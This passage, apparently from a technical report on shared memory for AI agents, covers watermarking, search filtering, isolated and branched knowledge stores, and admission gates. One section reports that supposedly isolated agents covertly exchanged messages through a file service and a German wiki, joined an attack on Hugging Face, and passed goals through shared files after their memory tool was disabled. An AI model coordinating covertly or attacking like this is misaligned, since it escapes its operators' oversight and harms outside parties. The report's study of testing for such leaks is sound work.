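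The Act leaves the choice of method to providers, but the code of practice is more specific. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out what it requires for text:

- Text in a structured file, such as a PDF, a Word document or an HTML file, needs both signed metadata and a watermark.
- Plain text of more than 200 tokens needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata.
- Shorter text needs no mark.

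The line between the first two is unclear on the web, because the code treats an HTML file as structured but text shown on a website as plain. Someone who copies a chatbot's answer into a web page will usually copy the watermark but not the metadata.

The European Commission lists 103 signatories to the providers' part of the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and DeepSeek are not on the list. If the Act applies to their systems, they still have to comply with it and would have to show that their own methods are adequate.

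It is less certain that search tools will be able to read the marks. Providers must generally offer a free detector, but because watermarks in plain text are less reliable, the code lets them restrict it to verified experts such as researchers, authorities and fact-checkers. The restriction is meant to be temporary. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes several ways to meet the 2027 deadline, including a common interface that passes each query to the right detector, and a public "signpost" in the content that identifies which detector to use. With either, a search tool would not have to try every company's detector in turn, but it would still need the company's permission to use the right one.

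### What a search tool could do with a mark

A search tool that can read marks could exclude marked pages, rank them lower or limit how many of them it returns.

Excluding machine-written pages works only as well as the marks that identify them. Suppose models wrote half of the pages that match a search. If the search tool recognises and excludes 60% of those, 29% of the remaining pages are still machine-written. If it recognises 90%, the figure falls to 9%. The control runs by Druck and Smith in effect had a perfect filter for self-authored articles, and the answers didn't collapse. Nobody seems to have tested an imperfect filter.

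*Ranking them lower* still allows a marked page to appear in the results if it is much more relevant than the others. For example, the tool could halve the page's relevance score. This would counter the advantage that self-authored pages had in the search results, but it wouldn't stop the model from over-citing such a page once it was in the prompt.

*Limiting their number* has the same weakness. In the simulations, a single self-authored article was often enough to start a collapse, so a limit of one such page in ten could still allow much of the damage.

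All three would work better if they targeted the model's own writing instead of all machine-written text, since AI authorship in general did not make a page more likely to be cited. A company that provides both the model and the search tool already has the key to its own watermark, so it wouldn't need anyone else's detector. If its models wrote an eighth of all pages and it recognised and dropped 90% of those, it would remove about 11% of all pages, and its models would have written 1.4% of the rest. In the earlier example, dropping 90% of all machine-written pages would remove 45% of the web.

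This approach has two gaps. Different models make many of the same mistakes, so pages written by other companies' models can still repeat the same error. A watermark may also identify only the company and not the specific model, and it isn't clear whether a new model favours its predecessors' writing.

The tool should run the test on the whole page when it adds the page to its index. Search tools often give the model short passages, and a passage of 50 tokens is too short for a reliable result.

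### What filtering would lose

An origin mark doesn't show whether a page is accurate. The AI-written pages in the experiment by Yu and colleagues were more accurate than the originals, yet adding them barely improved the final answers. These pages combined facts from the originals, so dropping such pages loses little as long as the originals are still online and the search tool finds them.

The loss is greater when a machine-written page contains something new. An agent may have tested software and published the only description of a bug. A translation may be the only version that a reader can understand, and Article 50 requires a mark on translations too. A search tool could add marked pages to its results only when unmarked pages don't answer the question. It could also treat a page differently if the agent published its test log, since other agents can check the log regardless of who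 wrote the summary.

Strict filtering would also give publishers a reason to remove marks. If marked pages disappear from search results, honest publishers lose readers to those who strip the watermark or use a model without one. The filter would then remove machine-written text from the publishers who disclose it and miss the text from those who don't. Mild penalties reduce this incentive, and so does treating unmarked pages as being of unknown origin rather than human-written.

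Developers can use the same marks when they choose training data. They can also, without anyone's cooperation, use pages that Common Crawl copied before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which are very likely to be human-written. Its archive goes back 18 years, and the date of a copy is harder to fake than the date printed on a page. But developers still need newer text to train models on later events.

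## Separate stores and staged sharing

Search filters apply to text that other agents can already find. People who run agents can also act earlier, by deciding which agents can read a new entry.

A sandbox is an enclosed space where a program can run without harming anything outside. Most sandboxes for agents limit what an agent can do, such as which files it can delete. In *AgentKernel*, a proposal for an operating system for agents, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that these sandboxes don't control how untrusted text gets into lasting memory. An agent can stay inside its sandbox and still write a false note that other agents later read. A sandbox for knowledge therefore has to limit which readers an agent's writing can affect.

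### From private notes to a common store

There are four main arrangements, from the most closed to the most open:

| Arrangement | Who can read a new entry | What other agents miss |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory | Only the agent that wrote it | Everything the agent learns |
| Team or task store | Agents on the same team or task | Lessons from other teams |
| Branch | Agents working in the branch, then everyone after a merge | New lessons, until the merge |
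| Common store | Every agent | Nothing, if they can find it |

Private memory keeps an error from spreading through the store, but the agent that made the error keeps rereading it, as Gemini did with its phantom interface bugs in the AI Village. A private store can also lose diversity, but a group of agents with separate stores keeps more variety than any one of them. For example, Druck and Smith's nine runs of the Twitch question kept nine different lists.

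Separate stores also make agreement more informative. If three teams can't read each other's entries and all record the same lesson, none of them copied it from another team's store. With a common store, a reader needs good provenance records to rule out copying. Either way, the teams may all have made the same mistake.

A team store also prevents mix-ups between entries with the same name. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store that the instructions presented as each agent's own workspace. In one run, two agents working on different number sequences both saved their answer as "eighth_term", so the second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. When the first agent looked up its answer and found 77, it noticed the error and submitted 52. An agent can easily recheck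 arithmetic, but it might not notice that someone had replaced a customer's address. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating shared state, giving it namespaces (prefixes that keep names apart) and logging its use.

Software can record an entry's audience as part of the entry. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) calls that audience the entry's scope. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that sharing should never widen the scope without enforcement. A summary of one team's notes should therefore stay with that team until someone decides to share it more widely.

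*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026) proposes an open design in which a whole population of agents add records of their work to one repository and retrieve each other's. But some entries are useful only to the person they came from. One employee's preferred way of naming files may not help the rest of the company, even though a method for writing a program might.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, built a system called ShareMem around this distinction. Agents share procedures, but each agent can look up only its own user's preferences. In another version, agents could also see other users' preferences, labelled with their source and marked as hints. One model, Gemma 4-26B, scored 57.6 out of 100 on a coding test with ShareMem, 50.1 with the more open version and 56.9 with no shared experience. Some agents applied another user's preferences despite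 the labels and explicit instructions not to. Separate stores don't rely on the model to ignore other users' preferences, as labels do, because those preferences never enter the prompt.

These arrangements can also be stages. An entry can start in an agent's private memory, move to the team's store and reach the common store last. ShareMem has two such stages: an agent first tidies its own memory, and only the changes that it accepts there become candidates for the shared pool. Hu and colleagues compared this with writing to the pool directly from the raw sessions, on three sets of coding dialogues:

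| Method | Average score | Average number of shared entries |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory first, then the shared pool | 69.3 | 19 |
| Straight to the shared pool | 65.6 | 76 |
| Straight to the pool, without ever editing old entries | 65.7 | 474 |

Staging gave the best score with the fewest entries. On one of the three sets, the staged pool ended up with a single entry and still had the highest score. So the shared pool may not explain the whole improvement, especially because Hu and colleagues also rebuilt the private memories for each staged run.

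### A branch and a merge, step by step

A branch lets an agent change a copy of the common store without affecting other agents. Suppose an entry in the store gives the payments service's file size limit as 5 MB, and two agents start separate tasks.

1. *Copy.* The software notes the current version of the store, known as the base, and opens a branch for each agent. It doesn't have to duplicate every entry. Under a method called copy-on-write, the branches share all unchanged entries and the software saves only the differences.
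2. *Write.* Each agent adds and edits entries in its own branch. Neither can see the other's changes, and agents that read the main store see neither set.
3. *Compare.* When the tasks are finished, the software compares both branches with the base, entry by entry.
4. *Resolve conflicts.* If both branches changed the same entry in different ways, a person or an agent decides what the entry should say.
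5. *Merge or discard.* The accepted changes go into the main store. If a branch turns out to be useless, the software drops it and the main store stays as it was.

The comparison might look like this:

| Entry | Base | Branch A | Branch B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest file | 5 MB | 20 MB | 2 MB | Conflict |
| Wait before retrying | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
| File format | CSV | CSV | CSV | CSV |
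| Overnight uploads | No entry | No entry | "Fail during backups" | Added from B |

The software needs the base to do this. With only "30 seconds" from one branch and "10 seconds" from the other, it couldn't determine which agent had learned something new.

### When two branches hold contradictory lessons

The two agents may disagree about the largest file allowed because one of them misread a test log or because the limit changed between their tests. Agent A may also have tested the live service while agent B tested a trial copy with a lower limit. In that case both are right, and the store should keep both figures and record which system each applies to. If it kept only one, agents using the other system would get the wrong limit.

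*LatticeMind* (2026) includes cases like this, in which live, trial and preview versions of a system coexist. It also replays the histories of two real software changes, mixed with later notes that draw plausible but wrong conclusions. On questions about these histories, a method that had a language model merge the notes scored 0.61, while joining the notes without a model scored 0.18. A model's judgement therefore helps a lot, but it leaves many questions badly answered, and the test covers only two histories.

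Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026), in *GitOfThoughts*, planted contradictory lessons in two agents' memories and merged them with git, a version-control program. Git reported the contradictions as conflicts, whereas joining the memories without git kept both lessons with no warning. A later agent would have followed whichever lesson its search returned. Shekar and colleagues have not yet tested whether agents with merged memories give more accurate answers.

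Git compares only the text of entries, not their meaning. If agent A changes the entry "Largest file" and agent B writes a new entry called "Upload failures", the two can contradict each other and still merge without a conflict. Two branches can also contain the same false lesson, which is fairly likely if both agents run on the same model, and Git then has no conflict to report. Someone has to compare the meaning as well, and the agent doing the merge needs to know what else is in the store. *Git Context Controller* (2025), a system that gives agents commands for branching and merging their notes, requires an agent to retrieve an overview of the project before it merges.

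Discarding a branch can lose knowledge too. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a software library that can run several attempts in separate branches, keep the one with the highest score and abandon the rest. That makes sense for a program, where only one version can go live, but in a knowledge store the failed attempts may contain the most useful lesson, which is what not to try. Shekar and colleagues keep failed attempts in the history with a "failed" tag, so agents can still search them.

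### Long branches and the cost of keeping them

The longer a branch stays open, the harder it is to merge. Suppose a store has 1,000 entries, and the branch and the main store each change 20 different entries per day at random. After one day, they will have 0.4 changed entries in common on average (20 × 20 / 1,000). After ten days, each will have changed 200 entries, and the average overlap will be 40. Merging every day would produce about four overlaps over the ten days.

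An agent in an old branch also works from outdated entries. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a small database that runs in a web browser, lets an agent rebase a branch, which means moving its starting point to the latest version of the main store while keeping the branch's own changes. The agent then has everyone else's recent lessons and mistakes. A designer who wants independent evidence from a branch should not rebase it until the agent has finished its tests.

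Computing resources matter if agents use branches heavily. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, report that agents at the database company Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid their changes 50 times as often. They argue that databases for agents will have to support thousands of nearly identical branches, which share data physically but never affect one another. The databases may have to reconcile these branches with each other as well as with the main version, which older methods weren't designed for.

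Existing databases are far from this. DAPLab's *Branchable databases aren't ready for agentic workloads* (2026), a post by a research lab at Columbia University, describes a 1,000-step test that imitates an agent exploring many possible plans and keeping the promising ones open. When the lab ran the test in March 2026, Neon completed 33 steps before it reached its limit of 20 active branches. Dolt, which creates branches with little overhead but reads from them slowly, completed 170 steps in two hours. *BranchBench* (2026), the paper behind the post, adds that none of the systems had a built-in way to combine results from many branches.

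A store of lessons is much less demanding, because one branch per task or per day is usually enough and the entries are mostly short texts. In Shekar and colleagues' tests, saving a lesson in git took about 15 milliseconds and a search took 48. The bigger drawbacks are the time people or agents spend resolving conflicts and the lessons other agents miss in the meantime.

### What isolation costs in useful learning

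The main experiment with ShareMem measures this loss directly. Hu and colleagues divided tasks on real websites among 20 simulated users, whose agents had to choose the right action on saved copies of web pages. No agent had its own experience with the websites it was tested on. On average across four language models, private memories raised the share of correct steps by 7.3 percentage points compared with no memory, and sharing raised it by another 3.2. Agents with private memories therefore missed about 30% of the benefit that shared memories provided.

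The loss was smaller when the agents had relevant experience of their own:

| Test tasks on websites that the agent already knew | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points |
| 99% | −0.1 points |

Other work also suggests that memory helps mainly with familiar tasks. Shekar and colleagues found that stored lessons didn't reliably help with new science and mathematics problems, whichever kind of store they used. Stored examples raised accuracy by 12 to 13.5 points when they were nearly identical to the problem. The models were mostly small, and larger ones may be better at applying a method to a new problem. But if agents can only reuse a lesson on almost the same task, teams that do different work lose very little by keeping separate stores.

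Isolation wastes more effort when many agents do the same work. Liu and colleagues had a model write 50 independent database queries for each question in a set. When they broke the queries into smaller operations, often fewer than 10–20% of the operations were distinct, so sharing could have avoided most of the work. *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) compared ten agents that pooled their experience with one agent working alone. The ten agents reached a success rate of 62% after 50 questions each, while the single agent needed 500 questions to do as well. Sharing divided the trial and error among the ten agents without reducing the total.

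All these gains depend on the quality of what agents share. The ShareMem memories in the website experiment came from correct human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with records of agents' own attempts, the proportion of correct steps fell by 5.9 points with shared memories and by 1.5 points with private ones. This 4.4-point difference is slightly larger than the 4.1 points that sharing had gained in what appears to be the same set-up, so sharing would no longer have been an advantage.

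Hu and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove private memories are more robust. The private memories contained only lessons from other websites, so they influenced the agents less, whether they were correct or not. The shared lessons were about the right website, and agents probably relied on them more, so they could help more but also do more harm if they were wrong.

Biases can also spread through memory. *Memory Contagion* (2026) filled agents' memories with past work chosen by an evaluator with a bias, such as favouring longer answers. Later agents running older models picked up the preference for length even when only 20% of the memory came from the biased evaluator, and the experiments found no safe level. But the newer models DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude 4.6 were immune, and a bias towards authority didn't spread in any of 15 experiments. So the benefit of isolation also depends on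 the model, and it may be shrinking.

These experiments were short and used fixed tasks, so they would miss the slow build-up of errors in the error-share model. Still, they suggest a reasonable default, which is to let agents that are new to a task read what experienced agents have learned from successful work on it. Agents that already know the task lose little by using only their own notes.

### Permeable borders

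Few designers will want complete isolation, so they need a way to think about partial isolation. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, provide one for markets in which agents trade with each other. They call these markets a sandbox economy, and define its permeability as how much events inside and outside it can affect each other. A completely sealed economy would be useless, because people could never benefit from it. A very permeable one could pass a crisis on to everyone else, much as automated traders are thought to have caused the "flash crash" in American share prices in 2010.

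Permeability is how easily entries move into or out of a knowledge store, and each direction has its own effects. A new team's agents could read the common store while other teams can't yet read the new team's store. The agents would benefit from existing knowledge without passing on their beginners' mistakes. A group of testers could instead publish to the common store without reading it. They would repeat some work, but their results would be independent of the entries already there.

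A small leak between stores can matter if nobody corrects errors. Suppose a false entry in one team's store has a 2% chance per day of reaching another team. If nobody corrects it, the chance that it gets out within 30 days is 45%, and eventually it almost certainly will. If reviewers have a 5% chance per day of catching it, the chance that it ever gets out falls to about 29%. Also halving the daily chance of a leak to 1% reduces this to 17%. Partly separating stores, like limiting writes, mainly gives reviewers more time to catch errors.

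Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving agents their own currency, which they could exchange for ordinary money only under certain rules. A similar rule for knowledge would let agents rely on an entry freely within their team but require a check before it counts as evidence elsewhere.

They describe permeability as a collective property that no single participant controls. Two teams' stores become connected if even one agent reads and writes to both, or if an employee copies notes from one to the other. A company can forbid this among its own agents, but when several companies are involved, each one's isolation depends on what the others allow.

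### Checking that separate stores are really separate

Agents can share information that their operators meant to keep separate. Abrahamsson and colleagues, drawing on an independent investigation, report that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through an internal file service, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's agents also spent about two months exchanging notes on a little-used German programming wiki, where independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents.

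Outsiders found more sites by searching for traces of agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a German researcher who told his own agent to search for the unusual names and repeated phrases that the wiki's visitors had used. A group of volunteers says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these sites contain a handful of posts, much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

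Agents can use each other's results through a shared store without being told to cooperate. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, two of the four agents each had half of a calculation and needed the other's result to finish it. Nobody told them that other agents existed. With the shared store, the agents looked in what they took to be their own workspace and used what they found there. Both gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in a second version that another researcher built independently. When the researchers gave each agent a truly private store that looked exactly the same, none of the 50 runs succeeded in either version.

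Giving agents separate databases or switching off their memory tool may not be enough either, because agents that use the same folder can still share information through it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Das and colleagues in which some agents passed goals to later agents through shared files after the researchers switched off the memory tool. DAPLab's *StateFork give agents a rewind button* (2026) notes that after a few steps, an agent's work has spread beyond the database into the rest of the computer.

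Operators should therefore test for separation instead of trusting the settings. They can first list every place where an agent can leave text, including caches, logs and temporary folders. They can then put a unique, harmless phrase in one agent's store and search for it in the other agents' stores, prompts and output. If the phrase turns up, there is a leak, even if nobody knows the route.

A divided calculation like the one in the experiment can serve as a second test. A correct answer shows that information got across, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that none did. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting", GPT-6 Astra's agents went from reading each other's entries in 50 of 50 runs to doing so in 1 of 50, although the store was still shared. If agents use a leak in only 2% of runs, 50 test runs have a 36% chance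 of missing it, and an operator needs about 150 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. The operator also has to repeat the test after any change to the model or its instructions, since removing one ordinary sentence changed whether the agents found each other's notes.

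## Checks before an entry is shared

Separate stores determine who can read a new entry. But if the entry is to reach more agents, a person or a program has to decide whether it should. The simplest software adds whatever an agent proposes. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, a preliminary report from IBM Research, argue that such a store fills up with duplicates, old advice and contradictions. They list six things the software could do with a proposal instead. Suppose a store contains the entry "The payments service rejects files over 5 MB":

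| Decision | When it fits | Example of a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Add | The store has nothing on the subject | "Uploads fail during overnight backups" |
| Update | The entry is right but incomplete | "The 5 MB limit applies to each file separately" |
| Merge | Two entries make the same point | "Keep files under 5 MB or the upload fails" |
| Replace | The entry is no longer true | "Release 2.7 raised the limit to 20 MB" |
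| Hold | The evidence is too weak to decide | "An 8 MB file went through once" |
| Reject | The claim is wrong, private or useless | "The service has shut down", after one failed connection |

Jayaram and colleagues say that a proposal awaiting approval must not influence any agent's behaviour. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for agents with a milder rule. If the tool that produced a piece of evidence can't prove that it is genuine, the system still displays the evidence but doesn't use it to promote a memory or change what the agent learns.

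Merging or replacing entries is riskier than adding them because it can remove a correct entry. The system in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) scores each entry, and when two entries are very similar but have different content, it keeps the one with the higher score. If the wrong entry scores higher, the correct one is lost, so the store should keep old versions.

### The arithmetic of a gate

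An admission check is a gate that lets some proposals through. Let f be the share of proposals that are false, a the share of true proposals that the gate passes, and b the share of false ones that it passes. The share of admitted entries that are false is then:

f·b / [f·b + (1−f)·a]

Suppose agents make 100 proposals and 20 are false. A check that accepts 80% of true proposals and 10% of false ones admits 64 true entries and 2 false ones, so 3% of the admitted entries are false. It also rejects 16 true proposals, so a fifth of the useful lessons are lost. If the check relies on a judge that misses the same kinds of errors as the agents and accepts 60% of false proposals, 12 false entries get in and the false share rises to 16%.

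| Gate | False entries among those admitted | True lessons lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% |
| Passes 80% of true and 10% of false proposals | 3% | 20% |
| Passes 80% of true and 60% of false proposals | 16% | 20% |
| Two independent gates in a row, each passing 80% and 10% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Passes 80% and 10%, but only 2% of proposals are false | 0.3% | 20% |

In the last row, more than nine out of ten rejections are mistakes, because the gate rejects about 20 true proposals for every 2 false ones. As agents become more accurate, a gate that was once useful can do more harm than good.

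A gate helps more over time than these figures suggest, because an error it keeps out can't be copied. In the error-share model's original example, 12.5% of the store ends up false. If a gate checks every rewrite and a rejected rewrite leaves the old entry in place, the figure falls to 0.6% with the better gate and 5.9% with the weaker one. This assumes the gate catches copied errors as easily as new ones. A gate that passes every copied error but stops 90% of new ones would leave 2.8% of the store false.

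### Running the claim

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) covers systems that store procedures for agents to reuse. Before storing a procedure, some systems test it in a sandbox, and others use a second model to judge it. A few translate it into formal rules that a program can check, or require a person to approve it.

Running the procedure is the strongest of these checks, because the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) tests this check with agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. When an agent completes a task, such as adding a contact to a phone, PreAct turns the agent's actions into a small program that can repeat them without a language model. Some of these programs run to the last step and press "Save" but never enter the name, so the phone doesn't store a contact. PreAct therefore resets the phone, runs the program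 from the beginning, and stores it only if a separate evaluator confirms that the task was done.

Li compared agents with and without this check on phone, desktop and web tasks. When agents repeated the tasks, their results improved with the check and got worse without it, as faulty programs accumulated. The difference was small, between 1.75 and 2.6 tasks per set, but in the same direction on all three sets. The check also preserves a large gain in speed, since the stored programs ran 8.5 to 13 times faster than an agent that worked out each task again.

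However, the test tasks came with an evaluator that could already recognise success, and few companies have one for every job their agents do. The check also requires a task that the agent can safely repeat. An agent can add the same contact twice on a test phone, but it shouldn't pay a bill twice to find out whether its method works.

*ENGRAM* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on an agent's records so that the agent no longer has to look them up. Before the system removes the records for a skill, it compares the newly trained model without them to the original model with them, on tasks set aside for this test. If it has no such tasks for a skill, it cannot run the test, so it leaves the records in the store, where people can still read and correct them.

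### Comparing a claim with its source

Many entries are facts, which software can't run. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) have a language model check whether the available text supports a proposed fact. The model scores the fact five times, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported), and the software admits it if the average is at least 0.7.

To test the gate, Zhang and Li made a false version of each true fact, usually by changing one detail, such as the country that someone had moved from, so half of the proposals were false. The table below shows the results with Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

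| Source of the facts | False facts among those admitted | True facts admitted | False facts admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations (50 pairs) | 34.1% | 58% | 30% |
| Shorter conversations about personal details (41 pairs) | 36.7% | 93% | 54% |
| Short artificial texts (1,000 pairs) | 1.2% | 100% | 1% |

Zhang and Li treat the last row as an upper bound, because the texts were short and unambiguous and the same model family wrote and checked them. The first two rows are more realistic. If only 20% of proposals were false, as in the earlier example, 11% and 13% of the facts admitted by gates with those pass rates would be false.

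Those two tests also made the gate's task easier, because Zhang and Li had already put the correct facts into the memory it consulted. It still admitted many false twins. A stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did better, admitting 68% of the true facts and 16% of the false ones from the long conversations. Taking ten scores from the same model instead of one improved precision on the artificial texts by at most two percentage points.

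The gate rejected 42% of the true facts from long conversations, mostly because the speakers had only implied them or had spread the evidence over many turns. A shared store would lose such facts unless someone proposed them again with clearer evidence.

A gate can also be trained to decide which entries to admit. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* describes one that combines five signals into a score, with weights fitted to conversations in which the right decisions were already known. The quality of those decisions limits how well such a gate can work. Zhang and Li object that a score for usefulness can't detect errors, since the false entry "Alice graduated in 2015" is as new and relevant as the correct entry, "Alice graduated in 2012". The objection is only partly fair, because one of the five signals measures whether the source supports the entry.

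A true entry can still do harm if an agent uses it where it doesn't apply. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) studied the memories that software puts into an agent's prompt. When the software included memories from unrelated areas and told the model to acknowledge but not adopt them, the agent still failed in 42.5% of cases. Stricter selection reduced failures by 17.5 percentage points with no change in how the software presented the memories. An admission check should therefore cover where an entry applies as well as whether it is true.

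### A second model as judge

A second model can judge almost any written claim, but it may make the same mistakes as the writer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

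More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges. A judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. The overrating was especially noticeable for models from the judge's own company.

A judge that works out the answer itself passes a false claim only if it also gets the question wrong and chooses the same wrong answer. The 60% agreement applies only when both the writer and the judge are wrong. If the judge fails on half of the questions that the writer got wrong, it passes 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the false claims. In the earlier example, 9% of the admitted entries would then be false. Assuming that a strong judge passes 60% of false claims is therefore pessimistic, although ConsistencyGate came close to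 that rate in one test.

Adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

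*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) requires two reviewers to approve each lesson, but warns that even unanimous approval doesn't guarantee a lesson is correct. The reviewers examine the existing evidence without testing the lesson. They may also see older memories alongside the official rules, so an error already in the store can influence the review.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) measured how much learning such gates can cost. It used artificial scenarios in which agents proposed true claims, false claims and copies of both. Adding up one set of its results gives:

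| Policy | False claims shared | True claims shared | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 735 | 739 | 50% |
| Language model as judge | 112 | 182 | 38% |
| Fixed rule | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Share nothing | 0 | 0 | – |

The judge blocked most of the false claims but also three-quarters of the true ones. The rule let through only 5% as many true claims as open sharing did. All ten of the false claims it let through were reworded copies whose label presented them as authoritative. False claims are probably rarer in real knowledge stores, so these checks would block even more true claims there for each false one they caught.

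### Storing everything or storing selectively

A gate is worthwhile only if it improves the agents' later work. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Each started with 100 to 180 examples in its memory and worked through between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for deciding which finished tasks to store:

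| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. Storing everything was worse than storing nothing, clearly so for the first two agents. The language model's approval nearly doubled the success rate on hospital records, but the driving agent did worse with it than with no new memories. The driving agent ended up with almost as many records under the language model's approval (1,161) as under the strict rule (1,178), so the difference in its success rate came from the quality of the records.

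Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent produces much the same output as before. It therefore repeats any mistake in the stored output, and if the gate admits the new result, the memory contains the mistake twice.

A poor judge can also do damage when it decides what to delete. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to bad results. On network attacks, the removals raised the success rate from 63.3% to 67.7% when they identified bad results using the known answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged the results.

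The strict rule stood in for careful human review, but real reviewers don't have the correct answers to check against, so they would probably do worse. Each agent also used only its own memory. In a shared store, the benefit of a good check and the damage from a bad one would both reach more agents.

### How Mozilla.ai's cq works

Mozilla.ai, a sister company of Firefox's maker, is building a store called cq that combines several of these checks. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), a draft proposal for the project, calls each entry a knowledge unit. In its main example, the payment company Stripe refuses a request because the sender has made too many, but returns the code for success. The unit contains a summary of the problem, a longer explanation and an instruction to look for an error message in the response even if the code indicates success. It also records the evidence,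 the people who approved it, and any units that it extends, contradicts or replaces.

A unit can pass through three tiers:

1. *Local.* An agent proposes a unit, which enters its own store immediately.
2. *Team.* A person approves the unit for the organisation's store. Other agents can confirm it if it works, which raises its confidence score, or flag it if it is wrong or out of date. The score starts to fall if nobody confirms the unit for 90 days.
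3. *Public.* If the unit could help outsiders, an agent removes the company's details and nominates it for the commons. A human reviewer accepts it, rejects it or combines it with similar nominations. Contributors may not review their own units.

People who don't work within an organisation can nominate units directly from the local tier. Nominating a unit never removes the original, so a company doesn't lose a useful unit if the commons rejects it.

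Preparing an entry for the public tier can change its meaning. In another of Wilson's examples, 12 agents in one company confirm that an internal risk-scoring service needs a 15-second timeout during batch processing, instead of the documented 5 seconds. In the public version, this becomes advice that internal services may need three times the documented timeout during peak processing. The 12 confirmations support the claim about one service but are very weak evidence for the general rule. A store that rewrites an entry this way should reset the entry's confirmations.

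The public service that Mozilla.ai launched in 2026 enforces much less than the proposal describes. According to the launch post, *cq exchange*, users get a private space where they can accept or reject their own agents' proposals in a browser. All agents can query the public commons, but only Mozilla.ai can add to it. Outsiders can't yet nominate units, and Mozilla.ai is still building the promotion process and the shared spaces for organisations, so the wider system of confirmation and review remains untested.

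### Whether use confirms a lesson

Mozilla.ai's first post about the *cq* project states that "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority." That is true if the use could have exposed a mistake. An agent that follows the Stripe advice after a refused request will either find the error message or not. Stripe's server produces each result, so every attempt adds some evidence, even if a thousand copies of the same model try it.

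Some advice seems to work whether or not it is right. Suppose an entry tells agents to wait 30 seconds before retrying an upload, when 5 seconds would be enough. Every agent that waits 30 seconds will succeed and confirm the entry. Since no agent tries a shorter wait, the store collects hundreds of confirmations for a rule that wastes time.

The value of a confirmation depends on how much more often a task succeeds when the advice is right than when it is wrong. If the task succeeds 95% of the time with right advice and 90% with wrong advice, one success multiplies the odds that the advice is right by only 1.06. It takes 13 successes to double the odds, while a single failure halves them. Agents therefore need to report failures as reliably as successes.

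Similar agents can also misread their results in similar ways, so their confirmations may be correlated. Under a standard formula for equally correlated observations, n confirmations with a correlation of r are equivalent to n / [1 + (n−1)r] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 847 confirmations in Wilson's Stripe example would be equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Wilson's design partly deals with this by counting organisations separately. He notes that three confirmations from three organisations may deserve more confidence than 800 from two. But agents in different organisations often run on the same model, and they all read the entry before confirming it. The store should also count how many different models the confirming agents run on.

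Hiding the entry from a random group of agents and comparing their results with everyone else's would be more informative. GitHub's test of Copilot compared agents with and without memories in this way. Agents without the entry may repeat a mistake that the store could have prevented, but some would also keep trying other methods, which addresses Wilson's worry that agents could all converge on the same practices.

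### Human review as a queue

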